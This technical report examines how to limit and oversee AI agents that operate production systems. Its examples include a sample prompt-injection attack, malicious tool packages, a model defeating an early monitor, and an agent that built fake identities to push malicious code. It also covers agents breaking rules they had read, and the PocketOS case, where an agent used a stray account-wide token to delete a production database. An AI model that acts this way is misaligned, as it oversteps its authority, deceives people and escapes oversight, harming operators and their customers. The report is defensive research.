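# AgentOps: auditing, isolation, signed skills and access control for AI agents that operate production systems

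## AI agents that operate live systems, and what AgentOps means

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, has a tool carry it out and reads the result. A tool is any function that the program can run for the model, such as a search through log files or a command that restarts a server. Companies now connect agents to production, the live systems and data that real users depend on. Engineers normally try a change first in staging, a copy of the system that no customer sees, where an error typically wastes a few hours of work. The same error in production can stop orders or destroy data, and some of that damage is permanent.

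AgentOps, short for agent operations, refers to the practices of deploying, limiting, observing and retiring agents in live use. The term also has a much narrower meaning and is the name of a commercial product. These practices would apply, for example, to an online shop's repair agent that reads logs, restarts services and rolls back faulty releases by restoring the previous version of the software.

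### One cycle of the repair agent

At 2:40 one morning, the shop's checkout page starts returning errors. Monitoring software counts the failures and sends an alert that starts the repair agent. In an older setup, the alert would have woken an engineer. The agent's program gives the model a text containing its standing instructions, the alert, and a list of available tools with descriptions. The model returns a structured request, roughly "read the checkout service's logs for the last hour". The model can only produce the request and has no connection to the logs, so the program parses the request, runs the tool, adds the log lines to the text and calls the model again.

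According to the logs, the errors began two minutes after a new release. On this pass, the model calls the tool that rolls a release back. The tool sends a command to the cloud provider's API, the interface through which the provider takes commands from programs. The provider rejects commands from unknown senders, so the tool attaches a credential, which is a secret or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The provider checks what the credential's holder may do, performs or refuses the rollback, and returns the outcome as more text. The model reads it, calls a tool to get a fresh error count, and then either stops or tries something else.

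The provider checks only whether the credential permits a rollback, not whether the rollback is wise or what led the model to request it.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent closely resembles the repair agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an alert about high memory arrives at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds that memory has climbed to 94% over two hours, finds no recent release, and retrieves a note that a restart fixed the same fault before. It then proposes a restart, which a person can approve or deny. Someone approves it, and memory falls to 42%. The agent acts through a "managed identity", an account that Azure keeps for the program. By default, that account has read-only access, and the customer must grant any further permissions.

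Someone also has to connect the model to its tools. According to *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), developers used to write a function for each task and then adjust its description for each model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, gave them a common way to make these connections. A tool's maker wraps it in an MCP server, a program that offers the tool in a standard form. The agent's program runs a client that connects to the server, and the server's description of the tool goes into the model's prompt. When the model picks the tool, the client passes the request to the server, which executes it and sends the result back through the client. The description matters for security because whoever built the server wrote it, and the model reads it alongside the owner's instructions.

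A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a kind of task. The shop's rollback skill might tell the agent to check whether the new release changed the layout of the database and, if so, to call an engineer, because the older software may be unable to read the new layout. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the skills for its operations agent as reusable modules that hold a team's runbooks, the written procedures engineers follow in an incident. Loading instructions gives the agent no new permissions, but the instructions affect how it uses the permissions it already has, and any scripts in the folder may run with those same permissions.

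### How far agents already work on live systems

Amazon's agent became generally available on March 31, 2026, as DevOps Agent (AWS, 2026), and is now called AWS Ops Agent. According to AWS, it proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and runs nothing until a person approves. In its Autonomous mode, Azure's agent carries out the fix immediately, and it can use almost any command in Azure's command-line tool, except deletions and commands that touch the store of secrets. Microsoft recommends that mode for incidents in staging and development, and human review for those in production. It also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before automating the kinds they consistently approve.

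*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run networks and IT systems, treats drafting a change and applying it as separate capabilities because they are different powers. Both cloud companies now sell the ability to apply changes. Their documentation is good evidence of what the products can do, but it doesn't show how many customers have switched the feature on.

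The best independent figures on usage come from *How are AI Agents used?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tracked 177,436 tools that developers published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million in about a year. Early on, most of the tools only read or analysed things. Action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from about a quarter of monthly downloads to 65% over 16 months. Tools for software development and IT made up 90% of all downloads.

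Download counts don't show how many tools are deployed, though. Browser automation and tools for controlling a computer drove the rise in action tools, and a coding tool on a developer's laptop may never come near production. Tools that a retailer builds privately for its own servers don't appear in public repositories at all. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of them with agents in deployment, and included 20 long interviews. It found that teams got reliability more from the design of the whole system than from better algorithms. But a survey of people who already build agents cannot show what share of firms have one, or what share let one change production. That last figure is missing, so the growth in agents that take actions is much clearer than how common they are in production.

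### Four sources of harm

The cloud provider received a valid credential and a well-formed request for the repair agent's rollback, and it would have received the same if the rollback had been a disaster. A disastrous request can come about in four different ways.

The simplest kind of failure is an ordinary mistake. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent. A patient asks it to move an appointment but keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first, then finds no new slot. Every call it made can return a success code, so ordinary log monitoring may not flag the error.

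Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that it wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data together as text and can confuse them. Suppose a visitor types into a shop's search box a sentence telling any automated maintenance system to switch off the payment checks. The shop logs its searches, so when the repair agent reads the log that night, the sentence enters the model's input. If the agent obeys, it uses its own credential to switch off the checks, so the visitor doesn't need one or have to break into anything. Wang and colleagues link this danger to giving agents more privileges than their job needs, which turns a manipulated output into an unsafe operation.

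An attacker can also supply one of the agent's parts. IT Brief UK reported research by the technology company Island on MCP packages that used fake signs of trust to appear legitimate and introduced malicious behaviour later, so an initial review would not have found it. Microsoft's incident-response team considers MCP tools the fastest-growing part of the supply chain for AI agents, and Microsoft has published a playbook against attacks through them.

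The remaining source is the model itself, which may pursue something its operator did not ask for, or pursue the set task by means the operator would never have allowed. This requires no attacker and is different from a mistake. In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent turned to real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI, the agent was trying to finish the exercise.

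The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. It is unclear to what extent the agent believed the scenario was fictional. An operations agent works with the usual filters on and has a more routine task, but it holds production credentials from the start.

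*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned agent, one whose aims match its owner's, needs limits on its authority, because the deployment determines that authority, not the model's alignment. A better model would presumably make fewer mistakes and fall for fewer planted instructions. Malicious components show most clearly why limits are still needed, since even a flawless model that calls a corrupted tool gives the attacker whatever access the tool's credential permits.

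### Where the word AgentOps comes from

The name AgentOps follows DevOps, MLOps and LLMOps. DevOps joined software development and IT operations, so that releasing software and keeping it running became one continuous process. MLOps extended this to machine-learning models, with version control and automated deployment. LLMOps added what large language models need, such as prompt management. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, explain why each practice was inadequate for the next kind of system: MLOps assumed a fixed pairing of model and dataset, and LLMOps still treats the model as a component in a pipeline that somebody else runs, so neither allows for a model that takes actions itself.

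They go further and argue that versioning and rollback fail for agents, because agents keep learning after release. That claim is too general. A repair agent with a fixed model, fixed skills and no memory between incidents does not change in this way, but the worry is fair for AWS Ops Agent, which keeps memories of past investigations and writes new skills from them.

In July 2024, AG2's *AgentOps, the Best Tool for AutoGen Agent Observability* (2024) announced that users of AutoGen, a toolkit for building agents, could add monitoring from a commercial product named AgentOps with two lines of code. That November, the paper *AgentOps* by Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) proposed the word for a branch of DevOps specialised for agents. It focused on observability, the ability to work out what is happening inside a system from the inputs and outputs of its parts. All 17 relevant tools it found could trace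 an agent's steps, but only six of the 15 in its feature comparison had guardrails, which are rules that limit what an agent does or pass doubtful cases to a person.

Dong and colleagues also ran into a lasting confusion between tools for managing agents and agents that do operations work. Their search for "agent" together with "DevOps" returned 618 software projects, and most of those they screened were agents that do operations work, with no features for managing agents. Wang and colleagues now call the use of agents to run other systems, as the repair agent does all night, AgenticOps, and keep AgentOps for running the agents themselves and keeping them in check. AIOps, an older term, covers any use of machine learning in IT operations.

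In the narrow sense, AgentOps means tracking what an agent did, what it cost and how good the result was. IBM's *What is AgentOps?* calls the field a "roughly-defined set of emerging best practices" and includes governance, but its worked example covers session replays, delays and the price of each model call. The 2025 and 2026 surveys by Wang and colleagues divide the work into four stages: monitoring, detecting anomalies, locating the cause and resolving the fault. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) finds that current platforms still mainly manage execution.

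An experiment in the 2026 survey shows that correcting errors afterwards has limits. Wang and colleagues ran 32 operations tasks three times each and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs.

| Setting | Correct final result | No unsafe operation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Repair after a failed final check | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Interruption during the run as well | 97.9% | 87.5% |

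Repairs made after the run fixed nearly every result but did not improve safety, because correcting an order does not erase the earlier change to the wrong one. Interrupting the agent mid-run helped a great deal. The detector caught all 72 planted faults, though it is unlikely to catch every real one. Even so, some harmful actions could no longer be undone by the time of the next check.

The wide sense of AgentOps addresses that gap by including control of an agent's authority throughout its life: who gave it the power to change production, how far that power reaches, who can stop it, and what happens to its credentials when the organization retires it. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) uses the term this way, in a framework where every task links a work request to an assignment, an authority and evidence. This report uses the wide sense from here on. It still includes tracing, but neither a trace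 nor an instruction in the agent's prompt can block a command. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) states the requirement: "The platform must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request."

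## What an authority boundary is and what makes it enforceable

An authority boundary is the line between the actions an owner wants an agent to be able to take and all others. To place that line exactly, it helps to write each possible act as a triple of an action, a resource and a condition. For the shop's repair agent, "roll back the checkout service within an hour of a new release" is one triple, and "delete the customer database at any time" is another. The owner then has three sets of triples to compare:

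- Intended authority, I, contains what the owner wants the agent to be able to do.
- Granted authority, G, contains what the agent's permissions formally allow.
- Reachable authority, R, contains everything the agent could in fact bring about.

The boundary holds, whatever text the model produces, when R lies inside I (R ⊆ I). If some triple is in R but not in I, then some output would make the agent do something its owner never meant to allow, even if the model has never produced that output.

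R can be much larger than G, but owners usually look at G because a cloud provider's permissions page shows it. An agent that can read files can use any working credential it finds in them. Other systems may also act on the agent's request with permissions of their own. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Unlike ordinary users, the compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file. In the lecture notes *25 Confused Deputy*, a user names the billing file as the debugging file. The operating system allows the write because the compiler has permission, and the debugging output overwrites the billing data. The repair agent would be in the user's position if it had no access to the payments database but could edit a configuration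 file for a nightly job that ran with an administrator's rights.

R also grows over time. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. This requires checking the file's current list of users, whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions that separate permission from authority and current from eventual bounds. An agent that can create new credentials has an eventual bound far beyond its present permissions.

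A program can also make R smaller than a credential's permissions suggest. Suppose the restart tool's credential works for every server, but the tool accepts only the name of the checkout service. The agent can then restart only that service, as long as the agent cannot read the credential. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, criticised earlier analyses for looking only at the formal arrangement of access rights, which had led to supposed proofs that certain systems could not enforce basic policies.

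### What a rule in the prompt changes

Let E(t) be everything that would happen if the model produced the text t. R is the union of E(t) over every text the model could produce. A sentence in the prompt such as "never delete production data" makes some of those texts less likely but does not change E(t) for any of them, so R stays the same.

Making a breach less likely is still worth doing, but the remaining risk grows with the number of incidents. If a rule leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach in each incident, and the incidents are independent, an agent that handles a thousand incidents has about a 63% chance of at least one breach.

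Measured rates can be far higher than one in a thousand. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as by making a payment without a required second signature. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user's instruction stated it, and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document that the task pointed to. The rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to keep going until the work was done and prompted them again if they stopped early.

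The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. Under this pressure to finish, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the agent had opened the passage containing the rule. In a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting in 87. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents recommended suppliers without a required certificate. The agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96.0% of 6,743 non-compliant trials.

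Lee and colleagues built their tasks so that an agent could comply only by stopping short, and ordinary work rarely puts an agent in that position. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular agent. The gap between how models treat a user's instruction and how they treat a document is more worrying for operations work, because operations teams keep many of their rules in documents such as runbooks and skills.

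### The reference monitor and its three tests

The usual tests of an enforcement point, the component outside the agent that allows or refuses each action, come from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them needed to write and run their own programs. Anderson assumed that one of these users was hostile and proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells.

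Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, with no exceptions.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the last requirement, no one could know that the mechanism worked correctly in every case. Saltzer and Schroeder later called the rule about every access "complete mediation". They also argued for keeping the mechanism small, because normal use doesn't reveal unwanted routes to data, and someone has to find them by going through the software line by line.

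Anderson's example of a system that failed was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off. The operating system was not a reliable monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check completely, and testers had already broken into it. Anderson put little faith in such testing as a source of assurance, because when testers fail to get in, the owner learns only that those people did not find a way. The same caution applies to a company that tests its agent with a few hundred hostile prompts.

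### Why a shell makes the tests hard to meet

An agent with only two narrow tools, "restart" and "roll back", each taking a service name, is fairly easy to control because a short program on another machine can check every call. Similarly, Anderson argued in 1972 that the machines of the day could support a secure system if its users could only run database queries and its builders were trustworthy, but not if users could write programs.

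A shell runs typed commands, including scripts the agent has just written, so an agent with a shell is again a user who can program. This makes it difficult to check every access, because the text of a command does not determine its effect. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor should allow the first and refuse the second. The condition in the triple therefore has to include the file's history. *Kairos* (2026) points to a related weakness in monitors that sit where the agent calls its tools. They detect only the actions the agent declares, such as "run this script", and not the network connection the script opens.

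Tether, a monitor from Google DeepMind and university researchers, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It holds back outgoing network traffic and records system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. It uses this record to work out where data could have moved. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the first file's contents as having passed to the second. It releases the changes only if the policy permits everything it has detected, and otherwise discards the copy.

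Protection from tampering depends on where the monitor runs. If the agent's shell runs under the same user account as the monitor, the agent may be able to edit the list of forbidden commands or stop the monitor. *Kairos* therefore puts the monitor on the host machine, outside the isolated environment where the agent works, and makes it the only channel out of that environment.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the enforcement mechanism be small enough to check. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and proved, for example, that the policy keeps secret data within the local network. Those proofs protect a real system only if the operating system's kernel, the system-call recorder, the file-system layer, the network proxy and the code that interprets the records all work correctly. A modern kernel alone is far larger than the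 operating system Anderson thought too big to check. A model told to get past an early version of Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts, and the testing exposed gaps such as a failure to track hard links, which are second names for the same file. Repairs brought the rate down to zero, but Anderson's point that failed attacks don't prove a system secure still applies.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

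On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, both gave first-hand accounts.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains, but it worked for every operation in the account. The agent sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request,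 and the API required no confirmation. The volume held the production data, which Crane says was gone in nine seconds.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, the token had account-wide scope, and the API treated the request like one from an ordinary deployment script. Railway's *Changelog #0288* describes the token the same way. Retellings are less reliable. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* at one point calls Cursor a Railway product.

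The backups also seemed to be gone. Crane cited Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had spread to the backup entries, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups off-site. Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery in an April 27 message, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

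Crane had also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to account for a mistake will write something plausible whether or not it describes the actual cause. But the reply does quote the rules, one of which forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of source code, so the rule did not cover deleting a storage volume. It would have prevented the deletion only if the model had applied it beyond git commands.

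Set I included changes to staging but not the deletion of a production volume. G is less clear, because nobody had assigned the token to the agent and PocketOS had wanted it only for domains, yet the token's permissions covered the whole account. Because the token was in a file the agent could read, everything it permitted was in R, including deleting the production volume. A more careful model might never have used the token that way, but it would still have been able to.

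Railway's API checked the request and the agent could not alter the check, but the API's rules allowed the deletion. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, comes with the warning that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. A different safeguard failed the test of complete mediation. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API carried them out immediately. Saltzer and Schroeder would probably have classed the delay as a way of preventing mistakes, which is useful but gives little protection when there is a path around it. Railway has since added the delay to the API, so if an agent with the same token started a deletion now, a person would have 48 hours to reverse it.

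A monitor on the developer's computer might not have helped much, because it would have had to allow traffic to Railway's address for ordinary deployments, and `volumeDelete` was inside an encrypted request to that same address. Tether, for instance, can so far decrypt traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. Railway's API was the first place where a program could easily read both the operation and its target.

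Crane blamed Cursor for safety features that did not work as advertised. Crane had more complaints about Railway: it required no confirmation, put no limits on tokens, and kept backups in the same place as the data. Crane wrote that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belonged in the API and the token system. Abdelwahab put more of the blame on the agent, whose reading of a task can drift, and on an old API path that lacked the dashboard's protections. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to create one that was too broad.

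Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane said that every token had full power. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in a single workspace or project, but nothing in the description suggests that these could have been limited to changing domains. Neither says much about PocketOS's own role in leaving a working token where the agent could read it, though Crane says the company would not have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

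An agent connected through Railway's MCP server can misuse a tool it is allowed to call, even though the server offers only a fixed set of tools. If the agent also has a shell and a token on disk, it can bypass the server. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools prevents such an agent from going rogue is therefore too strong.

### The argument for enforcement outside the model

Crane's remark about system prompts is a short form of a more general argument:

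1. A boundary is a limit that holds for every text the model might produce.
2. What the model produces depends on everything in its input, including text from strangers, and nobody can currently show that it will never produce a given request.
3. Prompts and further training change how likely each request is, but not what happens once the model has made it.
4. The model affects the world only through other components, which carry out its requests or refuse them.
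5. So only those components can put an act out of the agent's reach.

The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on the opening definition. Someone could reasonably ask why a limit that the model breaks once in a billion runs shouldn't count as a boundary, given that operating systems have bugs too. One reason is that attackers choose their inputs, so a failure rate measured on ordinary work is a poor guide to what happens when somebody searches for the one text that breaks the rule. Engineers can also repair a monitor once they know the cause of a failure, as Sistla and colleagues did with hard links, whereas a reworded prompt may still fail on a similar input. These are good practical reasons for the distinction, but external enforcement can still fail, and when the monitor depends on millions of lines of other people's code, the difference is partly one of degree.

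Placing a check outside the agent is not enough either. In several products, a second language model reviews each command before it runs. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with one of these, Claude Code's Auto Mode, on recorded runs of coding agents, some of which had a harmful side task.

| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped (of 344) | Harmless runs stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
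| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Tether's perfect score overstates how well it works, because the test included only runs in which it could record and interpret every action. This excluded background processes and database queries, both common in operations work. The researchers had also refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. The reviewing model's errors still matter. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts, could give different verdicts on the same run, and sometimes allowed connections that the written policy forbade. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, and nobody can test it completely in Anderson's sense. Like a better prompt, a second model lowers the chance of a breach but leaves R unchanged.

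*AgentBouncer* (2026) combines the two approaches. It intercepts system calls, uses a fixed profile to decide the cases the profile covers, and asks a language model whether any other request is necessary and safe. It stores each answer for the rest of the run and can extend an approval from one file to everything in the same folder. Reusing answers saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised being suspicious of any scheme that stores the result of an authority check, since circumstances may change after the check.

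### Harmful actions that the rules permit

The main objection to relying on external enforcement is that rules handle the crude cases, but the agent's safety still depends on the model's judgement. For example, the same rollback command, run on the same service with the same credential, can end an outage or leave the older software unable to read the database. A rule that permits the first may well permit the second.

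Sistla and colleagues found that, of the runs left out of Tether's main test, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other were beyond any formal monitor because judging them requires understanding the content. An example is a malicious code change in a file that the agent is supposed to edit. *Kairos* argues more generally that whether an action is authorised often depends on an intention that nobody can write down in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block an action will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through.

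A better condition in the rule eliminates some of these cases. For example, the repair agent's rollback skill includes an instruction to check whether a release changed the database layout. The deployment system could check this itself and refuse the rollback if the layout had changed, so the check would not depend on the model following its instructions.

An external check can also have facts that the model lacks. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is for HR and managers only, but nothing the assistant can see reveals this, so better judgement would not help. Across 60 such risky cases, each of five recent models committed between 54 and 59 violations. An external check with access to the company's records on people and documents judged 93.0%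 of all test runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that looked only at content. Wu and Gong wrote those records for the test, and a real company's would be much less tidy.

The objection still holds against the strict version of the boundary, because an owner usually cannot express I completely as rules when the work calls for judgement. An enforcement point can guarantee that R stays within the set the rules permit, but that set will include some actions the owner would regret. The rules therefore limit the worst that can happen, while the model's judgement affects how often something bad happens within that limit. For the repair agent, the deployment system can refuse every rollback across a change of database layout, and a planted log line cannot change that. But the system's rules cannot determine whether tonight's errors call for a rollback at all, so the shop still depends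 on the model for that decision.

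## Whose authority an agent acts with: identity and delegation

A deployment system must authenticate and authorise a rollback request before acting on it. Authentication establishes who sent the request, usually by checking a credential, and authorisation determines whether that sender may perform the requested action. Railway's API authenticated the request that deleted PocketOS's data because the token was genuine, and authorised it because the token's permissions covered the whole account.

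Agents complicate both checks because a single request often results from decisions by two parties. Suppose Dana, an engineer on call at the online shop, tells the repair agent to get the checkout page working again, and the agent chooses to roll back a deployment. The deployment system could treat the rollback as Dana's act, the agent's act, or the agent's act on Dana's behalf. That choice determines whose permissions the system checks and whose name it logs.

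### Acting as the user, or for the user

In impersonation, an agent sends requests with a user's own credential, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the agent from the user. In delegation, the agent receives part of the user's authority, and each request identifies both of them. Companies also give agents their own accounts, such as the managed identity of Azure's SRE agent, and requests from these accounts identify only the agent.

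| Arrangement | Who appears in the log | Whose permissions the system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Dana | Dana's |
| The agent's own account | The repair agent | The agent's |
| Delegation | Dana and the repair agent | Both, if the owner has set this up |

Impersonation is convenient because it works with systems that have no support for agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an agent that operates websites through a browser on the user's behalf, without outside services being able to detect it. But after a bad rollback, the log lists Dana as responsible, and the shop cannot cut off the agent's access without locking Dana out too. The agent can also do everything Dana can, including actions unrelated to the checkout page.

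Giving the agent its own account lets the log distinguish its actions from those of the people who use it, but it also lets those people borrow the agent's permissions. For example, a trainee who isn't allowed to restart the database can ask an agent with that permission to restart it.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) builds its permission model around the question of why a given agent may perform a given action on a given resource for a given user. To answer it, a system needs a record of who delegated to whom, the limits on that delegation, and a rule connecting the user's rights to the agent's.

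### How a program gets a short-lived identity

An agent needs some way to prove its own identity. Traditionally, a program reads a password or key from a configuration file, and anyone else who can read the file can use it too, as happened with PocketOS's token. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs an identity while they run, so that they need no stored secret. SPIRE is software that implements it. Engineers call a running program a workload, so this is known as workload identity. For the repair agent, it would work like this:

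1. An administrator adds an entry to the shop's SPIRE server. The entry contains a name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/repair-agent`, and the attributes a program must have to receive that name, such as running from a certain software image under a certain system account.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is running on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
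3. The repair agent starts up and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without sending any secret.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection and looks up that process's attributes.
5. If the attributes match the entry, the helper gives the repair agent a certificate with its name, signed by the server. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it before it expires.

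The certificate proves that a program with the registered attributes was running on a known machine, but not who asked for the work or what text the model had just read. If the agent has a shell, a script that it writes and runs will often have the same attributes as the agent, and can then obtain the same certificate. The certificate's short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy is useful, but does little to prevent an agent from making a mistake while the certificate is valid.

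### How one token can name two parties

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one app use another service. An authorisation server gives the app an access token that carries a list of permissions, so the user doesn't have to share a password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), companies that apply OAuth unchanged to agents end up with either impersonation, in which the agent reuses the user's token, or long-lived keys with overly broad permissions.

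Token exchange is an extension that avoids both. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released it in 2020 as RFC 8693. For Dana's request, the exchange could run as follows:

1. Dana signs in to the shop's operations console, which passes Dana's token to the repair agent along with the request.
2. The agent sends Dana's token to the authorisation server together with proof of its own identity, such as a signed SPIFFE token. It also names the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs.
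3. The server checks both proofs and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Dana's token can include a field, `may_act`, that names who is allowed to.
4. The server issues a new token. The `sub` field (subject) names Dana and the `act` field (actor) names the repair agent. The server can make the token valid only for the deployment system and only for a few minutes.
5. The deployment system checks the token, decides whether to perform the rollback, and can log both names.

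The standard also supports impersonation. If the agent leaves out the proof of its own identity, the server may issue a token that names only Dana.

If the repair agent passes work to a sub-agent, another exchange produces a token whose `act` field names the sub-agent, with the repair agent nested inside it. RFC 8693 requires services to base their decision on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The server's policy determines what the sub-agent's token permits, and the token format does not require permissions to narrow with each exchange. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from reducing the authority passed along it.

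### Permissions that only shrink

The usual rule for reducing it is that an agent may do only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If U, A and T are those three sets of permissions, the effective set is

E₀ = U ∩ A ∩ T

When the repair agent delegates to a sub-agent with its own permissions A₁ and a narrower task T₁, the sub-agent gets

E₁ = E₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ T₁

An intersection contains only what all of its sets share, so E₁ is a subset of E₀ however large A₁ is. The same holds for every later delegation.

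Suppose the repair agent asks a sub-agent, the log reader, to find out when the checkout errors began. The log reader's own role lets it read every log in the shop.

| Action | Dana | Repair agent's role | Task: fix the checkout | Repair agent may | Log reader may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read checkout logs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Read payroll logs | no | no | no | no | no |
| Roll back the checkout service | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
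| Roll back the search service | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Restart the database | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Edit customer records | yes | no | no | no | no |

The database row shows why the formula includes the user's permissions. The agent's role and the task both allow the restart, but Dana is not allowed to restart the database, so she cannot do it through the agent either. The payroll row shows the same rule further down the chain. The log reader has a broad role, but it gets no permission that the repair agent lacked.

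The 2:40 a.m. alert fits this scheme less neatly because no user made a request. The shop can name the team that owns the alert as the user, or leave U out of the formula. If it leaves U out, the agent's role has to be narrow, because only the task limits it further.

Muruaga's version of the rule covers prohibitions as well as permissions. Each delegation intersects the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, and merges the lists of forbidden combinations, so a sub-agent never has more permissions or fewer prohibitions than the agent that delegated to it. A forbidden combination consists of acts that are harmless alone, such as reading confidential documents and sending email. A repair agent could give each of those permissions to a different sub-agent and pass the text between them, so Muruaga's system keeps a history of the whole session and checks every new request against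 it.

To test the system, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. The test inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate tool call, so the results did not depend on how well the model resisted manipulation. On AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection tests, the success rate of data theft fell to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the domain. A further check, which compares each action with a task declared at the start, cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' completion rate on their proper tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Some attacks still succeeded, as expected, because the system does not judge whether a permitted action is the right one.

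The choice of the task's permissions, T, is one of three things that can weaken the guarantee. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a language model may select these permissions, even when cryptography prevents later delegations from widening them. If that model has read an attacker's text, T may be too wide from the start, and later delegations may still include permissions the task doesn't need.

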